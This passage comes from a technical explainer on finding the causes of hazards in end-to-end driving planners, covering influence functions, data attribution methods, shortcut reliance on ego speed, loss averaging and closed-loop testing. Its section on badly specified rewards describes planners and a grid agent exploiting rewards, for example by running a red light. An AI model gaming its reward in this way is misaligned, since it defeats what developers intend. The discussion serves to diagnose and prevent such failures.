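For the last distance, ℓ_i′ is 14 − 30 = −16, H is 1 and n is 5. The estimated change is −16/5 = −3.2, which would lower the prediction to 10.8 metres. The actual change is −4, because the mean of the other four distances is 10. The estimate falls short because it ignores the drop in curvature from 1 to 0.8 when the example is removed. Dividing −3.2 by 0.8 gives the correct change of −4. With 10,000 examples, the estimate would fall short by only 0.01%.

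A network has many weights, so ℓ_i′ becomes a list of slopes (the gradient ∇ℓ_i) and H becomes a matrix, the Hessian. An analyst usually cares about some behaviour Q, such as the planned speed at a red light, more than about the weights themselves. The estimated effect of removing example i is then

change in Q ≈ (1/n) ∇Q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ).

An example has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also changes Q.

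### Why the estimate can go wrong in a network

For a network with ten million weights, H has 100 trillion entries. Researchers therefore compress the gradients, approximate H, or leave it out. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) leaves H out and measures how closely the gradient of a training example matches that of a desirable one.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards around it. *Under the Influence* points out that neural networks usually violate such assumptions. Bae and colleagues gave three reasons for unreliable estimates, which *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises:

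- The random starting weights can affect the result more than the removed example does.
- Researchers add a constant to H to make it invertible, which changes the problem they are solving.
- Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum.

*f-INE* (2025) shows that three common attribution methods gave inconsistent scores when only the random order of the training data changed. Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. *IMU* (2025) cites a large study by Basu and colleagues that found the estimates often brittle in deep networks, but it also cites later work that defends them.

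Estimating the effect of removing a group of examples introduces a further error, because the formula treats each removal as if all the other examples were still there. If two of the five stopping distances were 30 metres and the mean were 18, the estimated effect of removing either one would be −2.4. The two estimates add up to −4.8, but removing both distances actually changes the mean by −8. The same problem occurs in a dataset with hundreds of similar unsafe recordings.

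### IF-CPS and violations of safety limits

Analysts often use prediction error as Q, but a planner can match a recording closely and still end up too close to another car. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts influence functions to software that controls physical machines and proposes three variants.

The safety variant replaces prediction error with a measure of how far the machine goes past its safety limits. For each limit k, a function g_k(x) is zero or negative when state x is safe. For a car that must keep a gap of 10 metres, g could be 10 minus the actual gap. The measure adds up

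(1/β) log(1 + exp(β g_k(x_t)))

over all limits and time steps t, where β sets how sharply it responds at the limit. Each term is almost zero when the car is well within the limit and grows with the size of the violation. Demonstrations that affect states near or past a limit therefore get the largest scores.

The trajectory variant still uses prediction error but multiplies the influence at step t by γ^t, with γ = 0.99. This gives early errors more weight because they have longer to build up.

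The propagated variant also multiplies the influence by the factor by which a small initial disturbance would have grown by step t. This factor comes from the equations of the machine's motion and the controller's reactions. After 20 steps, it is 6.7 if each step enlarges the disturbance by 10%, and 0.12 if each step shrinks it by 10%. Errors that the controller fails to correct therefore get more weight. The final IF-CPS score is the average of all three variants, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

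Li and colleagues tested IF-CPS on six simulated systems: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, a lunar lander, a quadrotor, a building's heating and cooling, and a chemical reactor. For each, they trained a small network on 100 demonstrations after making 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of them faulty. They measured how well the scores separated faulty demonstrations from sound ones using AUROC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). With 10% faulty demonstrations, IF-CPS scored 1.00 on the pendulum and 0.92 on the building, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for standard influence functions.

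The paper reports that IF-CPS did better than standard influence functions in 18 of the 24 settings, tied in two and did worse in four, but the rounded scores in its table give 20 wins, three ties and one loss. Beating standard influence functions is easier than it looks, because they scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, in 11 settings. IF-CPS scored below the random baseline in one setting, the quadrotor with 5% faulty demonstrations.

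Each result averages only three training runs, and some runs differed greatly. Several settings have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47, which three runs would give if two ranked the demonstrations perfectly and the third ranked them in reverse order. An engineer with one trained controller could not tell which kind of run produced it.

These tests were much simpler than tracing a hazard in a driving model. The networks had two layers of 64 units, and none drove a car or processed camera images. The researchers also planted the faults themselves, and real unsafe demonstrations may be harder to distinguish from good ones. The propagated variant needs equations for how the surroundings respond. Engineers have good equations for a car's own motion, but not for how other drivers will react to the car.

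### CUPID and robots that fail

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trace the success or failure of a whole task to individual demonstrations. They let a trained robot attempt the task several times and give each attempt τ a return R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, they estimate how much each demonstration ξ contributed to that choice. The demonstration's score is

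score(ξ) = average over attempts of [R(τ)/T × Σ influence of ξ on each action in τ]

where T is the length of an attempt. A demonstration scores badly if it encouraged the actions in failed attempts.

In one experiment with unbalanced training data, a robot arm had to put a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and put down. The trained robot only ever slid it. When the researchers shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably, the robot failed every time. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and a robot trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

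In a second experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, a white background appeared more often with horizontal pulls. The robot learned this association and often pulled horizontally against a white background even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. Rebalancing the data with CUPID raised the number of successes from 11 to 21 out of 25 attempts.

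All the demonstrations in both experiments were successful, so inspecting each one would have found nothing wrong. A method that selected demonstrations by quality favoured the more consistent movements, including sliding, and did not fix the problem. Likewise, a thousand recordings of good driving can teach a planner the wrong habit if nearly all of them show the same response.

A low score does not always mean that a demonstration is harmful. In one simulated task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, so most demonstrations were redundant. In another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse. CUPID also adds up individual scores without accounting for interactions between demonstrations.

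Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a robot model with billions of weights and reduced the calculation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. But its simulated demonstrations totalled 9.34 hours, whereas the larger of *CorrectAD*'s two training sets contains about 12,500 hours of driving.

### Attribution on driving planners

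In *PAD*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to estimate how valuable each of 208,413 simulated demonstrations was to three end-to-end driving planners. To check the estimates for one planner, DiffusionDrive, they divided the demonstrations into five groups by estimated value and retrained the planner five times, leaving out a different group each time.

With all the data, the planner's overall driving score was 84.31 out of 100. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.70 and 1.41 points, while removing the highest-valued group lowered it by 1.30. The rank correlation between a group's value and the effect of removing it was −0.90. Xu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.037, but with only five groups, an exact test over all possible orderings gives 0.08. The result is encouraging for large groups, but the experiment did not test the scores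 of single demonstrations.

Their results also show that extra data can add a hazard that is not visible in the average score. Adding the whole simulated pool to the real recordings raised DiffusionDrive's average from 84.8 to 85.5 but lowered its score in 32.2% of test scenes. Adding only the most valuable quarter of the pool raised the average to 88.3 and lowered the score in 11.6% of scenes. Even with three-quarters of the pool, the score fell in less than 15.8% of scenes, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

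PAD has a drawback for repairing a particular weakness. It weights each calibration scene by how well the planner already does there, and the weight is negative when the result is below average. PAD therefore lowers the value of a demonstration that would bring the planner closer to the reference path in such a scene. CUPID can use negative weights safely because it applies them to the robot's own failed actions, whereas PAD applies them to the path the planner should have taken. A developer investigating red lights would do better to define Q as the behaviour at red lights.

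The three planners' scores for the value of each demonstration were barely correlated, with rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. For each pair of planners, Xu and colleagues divided the number of demonstrations in both planners' top quarters by the number in at least one, which gave 0.146 to 0.155, compared with 0.143 expected for two randomly chosen quarters. They conclude that the value of a demonstration depends on the planner. This is plausible, but noise in the scores would produce the same pattern. Comparing scores from two training runs of the same planner would show how much of the difference is noise.

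*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects data by domain instead of scoring individual scenes. The method estimates how the planner's driving scores change as each domain grows, then adds data where the gain is largest. It outperformed the alternatives with up to 80% less data. A domain where performance is still rising steeply probably has too few examples, so the method is useful for finding scarce cases.

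An analyst can also trace a feature inside a model to its training data. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) fitted a simple formula that uses a language model's sparse-autoencoder features to predict when the model refuses a request. It then estimated how each of 200 training examples would change the formula. Some examples mostly affected features they were not meant to affect, and leaving them out improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. The same approach might identify the recordings from which the planner GTRS learned to connect the car ahead with the traffic-light score.

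### Groups of scenes where a model fails

All of these methods start from a behaviour that somebody has chosen to explain. A single failure seldom shows which kind of defect caused it, but a group of similar failures, called an error slice, may. To find an error slice, researchers usually convert each image or object into a list of numbers, group similar lists, and look for groups with high error rates.

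*VISLIX* (2025) found 13 slices for a car detector. One consisted mainly of airport scenes. In another, only 12% of the detections were correct. Experts who examined the slices concluded that snow or branches covering a car could make the detector miss it, which would point to too few examples of covered cars in the training data. They also found cars that the detector had recognised but the annotators had missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) provides a benchmark of slices that experts identified from real failures of several detectors. Researchers can use it to check whether a search method finds these slices.

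Failures that look different can have the same cause, so *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) groups failures by likely cause instead of appearance. A vision-language model describes a likely cause for each failure, then a language model sorts the causes into categories. The paper applies this method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers. The resulting categories include rear-end collisions, failures to give way at junctions and unsafe lane changes.

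Their best evidence that such categories help with repairs comes from an indoor robot that often failed near blank walls, thin objects and narrow gaps. With 40,000 extra training samples from places like these, its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was collected uniformly. The model's explanations are less dependable. On real robot failures with known causes, they agreed with the experts' explanations 57% of the time, and Gupta and colleagues warn that they can be plausible but wrong.

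Simulated tests can produce thousands of nearly identical failures. *Dynasto* (2026) groups them by events, such as another car braking ahead in the same lane, so that two cut-ins at slightly different positions count as one type of failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reduces the failures of commercial planners to a few basic patterns. These patterns caused collisions again in identical and similar scenarios.

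### Missing situations have no example to blame

Attribution ranks only the examples in the training data. If the hazard comes from a situation that nobody recorded, no example in the ranking caused it, but the ranking will still have a top entry. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the estimated effects of removing each one also sum to zero, whatever Q is. Unless every effect is zero, some examples will therefore appear to increase the hazard and others to reduce it. In the stopping-distance example, removing the 30 has an estimated effect of −3.2 and removing each of the four 10s has an estimated effect of +0.8, for a total of zero.

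Suppose all five distances are accurate measurements on dry roads, and the car skids into a junction on ice. One of the measurements would still rank highest, but deleting it would not teach the model about ice. CUPID could fix the recycling-bin robot only because a third of the demonstrations showed the other technique. If they had all shown sliding, CUPID could only have ranked some sliding demonstrations above others.

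To find a gap in the training data, an analyst needs another source of situations to compare it with. One option is to list the situations the car must handle and count the training examples of each. For the planner that learned to follow other cars, a search of its training data for red lights with no car in front would return nothing. UniSTPA's lists of possible causes can suggest what to count, and *Argoverse* shows that a detailed map makes it easy to find scenes such as turns and junctions.

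Another option is to generate dangerous situations and see where the planner fails. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) writes these situations as formal rules, creates scenarios that satisfy them, and tests published planners in closed loop on scenarios where a crash is avoidable. In 64 cases where the vehicle ahead braked, Flow Planner failed in 42%, compared with 13% when the generator used its default setting. Diffusion Planner failed in 11%, compared with 8% at the default setting.

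To find out whether missing data caused a failure, the analyst can search the training data for scenes like the one where the model failed. The scenes must match in details that matter to the driving decision, such as whether a car is waiting ahead at a red light. If none match, a gap in the data is the likely explanation. If many do, the analyst can next check their labels, how the drivers behaved, and whether one response dominates.

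Once developers know about a gap, they can record or simulate the missing situation. *CorrectAD* automates part of this. A vision-language model classifies the cause of each collision, and a video generator produces similar scenes for retraining. Ma and colleagues report that this corrected 62.5% of the failures on a public dataset and reduced UniAD's collision rate from 0.31% to 0.19%. For a second planner, VAD, the rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%.

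They argue that retrieving similar scenes from existing data cannot deal with unseen failures, so they generate new ones. But the generator takes its road layouts and scene descriptions from the training set, so it may not produce arrangements that the set lacks. The system also counts only collisions as failures, so a planner that drove through a red light at an empty junction would not trigger it.

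## Tracing a hazard to the architecture or the training objective

Adding training recordings does not always remove a hazard. A planner trained on thousands of recordings of debris may still miss debris because of a flaw in its architecture, such as early layers that blur small objects. Another planner may detect an obstacle reliably and still steer into it because its training objective, the number that training minimises or maximises, favours the average of two safe paths, one on each side of the obstacle.

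### How a design can make a hazard likely

Cameras produce more data than a car's computer can process in time, so designers have to choose what to discard. *EponaX* (2026), from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, describes a planner that runs ten times a second in a real car with six cameras. The planner compresses each of the five surround views by a factor of 16, to 128 tokens (lists of numbers that each describe one patch of the image), compared with 512 for the front camera.

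If the 128 tokens form 8 rows of 16 and the camera covers 60 degrees, each token spans about 3.3 metres at a distance of 50 metres. A motorcycle approaching from behind would fill perhaps a quarter of a token. The token holds many numbers, so it could still represent the motorcycle. But the compression step is trained to reconstruct recorded images, and a small, rare object adds little to the reconstruction error. An analyst could check whether the tokens retain motorcycles by training a simple classifier to find them there and noting the distance at which it starts to fail.

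Information can also be out of date when it reaches the planner. If two cars approach each other at 100 km/h each, an object list that is 0.3 seconds old places the oncoming car almost 17 metres too far away. Many planners also combine earlier features with current ones, and they need data on the car's own motion to align them. When Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) withheld this data from part of a planner in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, moving objects became blurred in the planner's internal map.

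They withheld it because of a design flaw that researchers have studied far more closely. Most planners receive the car's "ego status", which includes its speed, acceleration and turning rate, and often the navigation command. If the network mixes this in early, the plan can depend almost entirely on it rather than on the view of the road.

### Planners that score well without seeing the road

Researchers at Baidu built a planner that received only the car's past path, speed and similar data, with no cameras or other view of its surroundings. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that the planner's path error on nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving, was about 20% lower than that of planners with perception, although those planners had fewer collisions.

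Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it, and kept the rest. They called the result Ego-MLP. They also compared versions of UniAD and VAD trained with and without ego status, and added a measure of how often the planned path crosses a kerb:

| Planner | Average path error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
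|---|---|---|---|
| Carry straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with ego status and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

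When given blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its path error rose by only 9 cm. It still did much better than the version with working cameras but no ego status. This is partly because 73.9% of the driving in the dataset is straight ahead, and continuing as before is usually right.

When Li and colleagues halved the speed they gave to VAD, its path error rose to 3.19 metres. This is weaker evidence of a flaw than a planner barely reacting to blank camera images, because any planner given the wrong speed will probably plan the wrong distance.

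The shortcut also affects what the network learns. Training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, so if speed alone predicts most paths, the network has little error left from which to learn about the road. Li and colleagues' own planner trained much faster with ego status. Its internal map was most active around the car and often behind it when ego status was included, but most active ahead of the car when it wasn't.

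Some later models have the same weakness. According to *PixelPilot* (2026), the vision-language-action models OmniDrive and Impromptu-VLA planned more accurately with ego status alone than with images alone. PixelPilot, which plans in the camera image and then converts the result to three dimensions, had a lower error with images alone (0.71 metres) than with ego status alone (0.90 metres).

### A planner with two streams

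Tang and colleagues blame the early mixing of ego status with the view of the road. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, builds on VAD but has two streams. One plans from a bird's-eye map that the network builds without ego status, and the other uses ego status in the conventional way. A final module combines the two plans. To reduce the blur in the first stream, they trained its map to resemble the second stream's. This could let some speed information back in, but they argue that the amount is negligible.

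On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an average path error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for VAD. On a set of turning scenes, where carrying straight on is wrong, the error fell from 0.92 to 0.63 metres.

Tang and colleagues then gave both planners false speeds:

| Speed given to the planner | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
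| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

AdaptiveAD reportedly relies much less on ego status than VAD does. The test with the speed input set to 100 m/s supports this, but no car would report that speed in ordinary use. With the input set to zero, VAD's error grew to 9.1 times its normal value and AdaptiveAD's to 8.7 times. In Bench2Drive, a set of test routes in the CARLA simulator, setting the speed to zero lowered each planner's score by about 30 points out of 100. AdaptiveAD is the better planner, but it retains most of the dependence on speed.

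### Retraining with one change

The numbers above compare two finished planners that differ in several ways. To find out what one part of the design contributes, researchers use ablation by retraining. They train the planner again from the start with that part changed, and keep the data, the objective and the length of training the same. If h is the rate of a hazard, such as driving into a stopped car, the effect of changing architecture A to A′ is

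effect = average over random starts of [h(A′, data, objective) − h(A, data, objective)].

The averaging matters because two training runs of the same design can produce different results. Tang's group reimplemented VAD for two papers and got collision rates of 0.28% and 0.38% on the same dataset, so a gap of a few hundredths of a percentage point between two designs may not reflect a real difference between them.

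The AdaptiveAD paper tests the model by adding one component at a time. The split into two streams lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15% but raised the path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. Training one map to resemble the other lowered the collision rate to 0.08%. Two further components cut the path error to 0.47 metres but raised the collision rate to 0.12%. The split may therefore have made the planner safer, but it did not produce the gain in accuracy. Showing that the split reduces dependence on speed would require repeating the false-speed test at each step.

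Removing a part can also destabilize training. *ProDrive* (2026) couples a planner to a module that predicts the surroundings. When the researchers removed one connection between the two, some of the training losses grew sharply after a while, so worse driving could come from unstable training as well as from the missing information. In another run, they kept every part and blocked only the corrections that the prediction module sends back to the planner during training. The resulting network had the same parts as the full model, so any difference between them came from the training signal.

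*Beyond Planning* (2026) used a similar test on a planner trained together with a steering and speed controller. A setting, λ, determined how much of the controller's error reached the planner. Blocking the error (λ = 0) made no clear difference to driving. Passing it on in full (λ = 1) raised the average error of the planned route from 0.165 to 0.207 metres and made the driving significantly worse. The objective alone had distorted the route, since the parts and data were the same.

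### What an average loss hides

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left, the other half pass 1.5 metres to the right, and nothing in the scene shows which side a driver will choose. If the planner outputs a single sideways position y, its average squared error is

½(y − 1.5)² + ½(y + 1.5)² = y² + 2.25.

The error is smallest at y = 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. Passing on either side is safe but has an error of 4.5, twice as large. More recordings of the same kind would only reinforce the planner's output of the middle path.

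Many developers instead use absolute error, which *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes as common for driving. When drivers in this example split evenly between the two paths, the average absolute error is 1.5 at every position between them, so training pushes the model neither toward the obstacle nor away from it. If 60% of drivers pass on the left, the absolute error is smallest on the left-hand path, while the squared error is smallest 0.3 metres left of centre, where the car would probably still hit the obstacle.

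*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that shrinks exponentially with distance from the recorded path, partly to prevent this kind of averaging. With the paper's settings and a recorded car moving 1 metre per time step, the middle path would earn an average position reward of 0.61, and a path on either side would earn 0.68. The planner should therefore pick a side, although the advantage is smaller than the paper's formula implies, because that formula leaves out the drivers who chose the other side.

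An average can also hide a rare failure. Suppose merges make up 1 frame in 1,000:

| Model | Error when cruising | Error when merging | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.110 |

Model A has the lower training loss, even though its merging error is ten times the other model's. Weighting each merge frame by 2.5 would give the other model the lower loss, and so would using a dataset in which 1 frame in 400 was a merge.

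Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in real driving data. They trained their own planner to recognise lane markings and road edges in addition to planning a path. This cut its collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised it on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. Because turns made up only 13% of the scenes, the overall rate got worse. A team that looked only at the average would have dropped the change without noticing that it made turns safer.

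### Small errors that grow

*OPTED* (2026) points out that in imitation learning, the planner gets corrections only for situations that the human driver visited. If the planner points the car one degree off course at 50 km/h, the car is 24 cm to the side after one second. If the planner has never learned to steer back, the car is 2.4 metres to the side after ten seconds, probably in another lane.

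In a simple model, the planner has a small probability ε of leaving the situations it knows at each moment, and it makes a mistake at every moment after it leaves. Over T moments, it makes about εT²/2 mistakes on average, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the average is 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 for a planner that recovers immediately. Canevaro and colleagues cite a formal version, in which the planner performs worse than the expert it imitates by at most 2T²ε. If an expert also labels the situations that the planner gets into (a method called DAgger), the limit grows only in proportion to T. Both limits describe the worst case and don't predict how a planner will typically perform.

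Open-loop scores hide these errors because each test starts from the human driver's position and speed, so a planner's drift does not carry over from one frame to the next. The starting speed also reveals part of the correct response. If the human had already begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner can score well by continuing to brake.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) measured how much this matters in *Driving on Memory*. They replaced the live scene input of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. The altered planner had information about the road layout and its own speed, but none about the cars, pedestrians or state of the traffic lights ahead.

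| Test (higher is better) | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with road users added | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

On version 1 of NAVSIM, which scores a single four-second plan, the planner without cameras lost less than three points. In the first stage of version 2, it scored 100.0 for obeying traffic lights, compared with 99.8 for the version with cameras. GTRS's near-perfect traffic-light score is therefore poor evidence that GTRS responds to the lights.

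Without a current view, the planner's score fell by almost half in Bench2Drive, where the car starts from rest and the planner's decisions affect the situations it faces next. But a closed loop alone is not enough to expose the problem. In HUGSIM, where the scenes come from 12 mostly straight routes, the same planner lost only four points.

Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network by plain imitation and by closed-loop practice in a simulator, with a reward for staying close to the recorded driver's position and speed. They tested it on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. When other traffic reacted to the car, the network scored 32.36 after imitation and 86.51 after practice. They repeated the comparison with networks of 112,000 to 8.7 million weights, and practice consistently scored 53 to 55 points higher. The training method therefore mattered much more than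 the size of the network.

Plain imitation is a weak baseline, however. Published imitation planners with altered training examples and other aids scored up to 83.31. When Canevaro and colleagues adapted three such planners to their method, the scores rose by only 1.3 to 5.3 points.

### Badly specified rewards

Practice in a simulator exposes the planner to its own mistakes, but what it learns then depends on the reward. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* notes that developers often combine safety, comfort, efficiency and obedience to traffic rules into one number. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre driven within a fixed time and subtracts 500 for a collision. A car travelling at 10 m/s misses out on about 300 points by waiting 30 seconds at a red light. If driving through would cause a collision one time in ten, the car would lose 50 points on average, so the best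 policy under this reward is to run the light.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a reward is "hackable" if optimising it can lower the true reward, meaning what the developers want. By that definition, most practical rewards are hackable to some degree.

Fixed penalties for breaking rules have the opposite problem, because safe driving sometimes requires an exception. Canevaro and colleagues give the example of a car that may have to leave its lane or, where the law allows, pass a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle. Their reward follows the recorded driver instead of such rules, so it also reproduces that driver's bad habits.

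Other cars in the simulator follow their recorded paths and do not react, so a planner could drive through one and keep collecting reward for staying near the human driver's path. The simulated drive therefore ends at a collision, with a penalty. Without that rule, the planner's score fell from 86.51 to 79.14.

The reward also discounts future outcomes, multiplying their value by 0.7 for each second of delay, which gives a planning horizon of about 3.3 seconds. A collision ten seconds away counts for only about 3% of its full penalty, so training does little to make the planner prepare for a hazard that far ahead.

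An objective that is too narrow can also do harm outside reinforcement learning. After UniAD's network plans a path, the system normally adjusts it to keep the car away from other road users. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because the adjustment does not account for the edge of the road. NAVSIM treats collisions from behind leniently, so the planner iPad may likewise have gained nothing by using its rear camera.

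Bad behaviour can come from a flawed reward or from training that failed to find the behaviour that earns the most. In a teaching example from *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent on a grid walks into a pit that its designers wanted it to avoid. If the pit's reward is 5, this is a training failure, because the agent would earn more by reaching the goal. Above about 7.8, entering the pit earns more, so an agent that does so for a reward of 20 is doing what it was trained to do. More training could fix the first case but not the second. For a driving model, developers can calculate the reward of a safe path and compare it with what the planner earned. If the safe path earns more, training failed to find it, and if it earns less, they need to change the reward.

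### CausalVAD

The group behind AdaptiveAD has also tried to remove false associations during training. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, start from the idea that the general context of a scene is a confounder. If other cars usually brake at junctions, for instance, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. Their method has four steps:

1. Run an already trained VAD over all the training data and collect its internal descriptions of objects, map elements and moving road users.
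2. Group similar descriptions. The centres of the groups (10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for road users) stand for typical contexts.
3. Add modules to a new VAD that estimate how much of each description the context alone would predict, and subtract some of it. Another module adjusts how the network classifies objects and map elements.
4. Train the new planner from scratch with the original loss.

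Tang and colleagues compared the result with VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD:

| Measure | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Path error on nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Collision rate on nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Path error in turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Path error with speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive routes completed successfully | 14.18% | 19.42% |

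The improvement in turns and the lower collision rate are consistent with a planner that has fewer false associations. The false-speed test is weaker evidence. Setting the speed to zero multiplied VAD-tiny's error by 9.4 and CausalVAD's by 8.9, so CausalVAD depends on its speed input nearly as much as VAD-tiny does. CausalVAD also fails four out of five closed-loop routes, while DriveMoE, another planner in the comparison, completes almost half.

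It is also unclear whether the gain comes from removing confounding. The collision rate was still 0.15% with roughly half as many contexts, and 0.13% with nearly twice as many. The exact contexts seem to matter little, so the added modules might help simply by giving the network more capacity. Retraining with random contexts instead of the learned ones would test this.

CausalVAD also cannot separate the effect of a red light from that of a stopped car if every red light in the recordings appears with a stopped car, because subtracting the context adds no information.

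### Dividing the blame

Researchers have given at least three explanations for why planners rely on their own speed. Li and colleagues emphasise the dataset's many straight roads and the scores used to judge planners. Tang and colleagues say the root cause is that ego status, which includes speed, is mixed in early. Canevaro and colleagues point to open-loop training. They note that Diffusion Planner, a published imitation planner, loses nearly 10 points in closed-loop driving when it receives ego status. The same kind of input improves their own planner, which learned by practice.

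All three can be right. The obstacle in the middle of the road shows how. The planner steers into it only because of a combination:

- The data contains passes on both sides.
- The architecture allows only one output path.
- The objective is the squared error.

Changing the data, the architecture or the objective alone can remove the hazard. The planner would learn to go left if the data contained only left-hand passes. If it could output several paths with a probability for each, it could represent both sides and choose one. With Canevaro and colleagues' reward, it would score higher by picking a side. Each change removes the whole hazard, so an analyst who assigned blame by the effect of changing each factor would assign 100% to each of the three.

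A hazard can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a planner ignores red lights because every recorded red light has a stopped car in front of it, and its early layers also shrink the image until the colour of the light is lost. Adding recordings of red lights without a stopped car would not fix the planner, because the network still could not distinguish the colours. Preserving the colour would not fix it either, because the original recordings would still let the network learn when to stop from the car ahead. An analyst who tested these changes one at a time would see no effect from either and might wrongly rule out both causes.

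To detect such combinations, developers have to train every version. Two options each for data, architecture and objective make eight planners, or 24 with three random starts each. This may be practical for a small planner, but probably not for the largest driving models.

"The cause" of an internal hazard can therefore mean different things. It can mean a factor that would remove the hazard if it alone were changed, and there may be several of these or none. It can also mean the factor that departs from good practice, which matters for assigning responsibility, or the one that developers can change with the fewest side effects. In the obstacle example, deleting the right-hand passes from the training data would remove the collision, but the planner would then go left even when the left side is blocked, so changing the output is the better repair. A tester can't check the claim that the architecture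 is to blame, but can check whether a planner with a single output path, trained on this data with squared error, drives into the obstacle.

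## How to tell whether a traced cause is the real one

An analyst can trace a hazard to a particular feature, group of recordings or design choice and still be wrong. The suspect may only accompany the real cause, or the experiment that seemed to confirm it may have upset the planner in some unrelated way. A diagnosis becomes more credible as it passes harder tests:

1. The suspected cause is present when the hazard appears.
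2. Changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour.
3. Changing something else by a similar amount does not.
4. Repairing the cause removes the hazard in new scenes.
5. The repair holds in closed-loop driving and creates no new hazard.

### Testing a diagnosis of red-light running

Suppose a planner runs red lights in a simulator, and an analyst suspects that it relies on the car ahead instead of the light. The lane ahead was empty in all 20 failures, which is consistent with that explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the lane is empty anyway. If it is empty at 90% of the simulator's red lights, 20 failures unrelated to the car ahead would all occur in empty lanes about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it is empty at half of them, the chance is about one in a million. Checking whether the suspected cause was present in each failure can also rule it out quickly. If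 the planner had once steered round a waiting car and through the light, reliance on the car ahead could not explain that failure.

Next, the analyst changes the suspected cause by removing the stopped car from a scene where the planner stopped correctly behind it, and checks whether the planner now drives through the red light. Adding a stopped car to the failed scenes would prove little, because any decent planner stops for an obstacle.

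If the planner drives through, the editing could still be responsible, since it may leave traces in the image unlike anything in the planner's training data. The analyst therefore also removes a parked car of similar size from the roadside and checks that the planner still stops. For a feature inside the network, a fair control is to alter other features by the same amount. If an analyst alters the suspected feature and 19 random ones, the suspected feature has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect even if it is no different from the rest. Motzkus and Bernhard reported no such comparison for the three features they silenced in GTRS. For training data, the equivalent control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen recordings and retrain.

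A suspected cause that shows no effect may still be real if a second flaw can sustain the hazard by itself.

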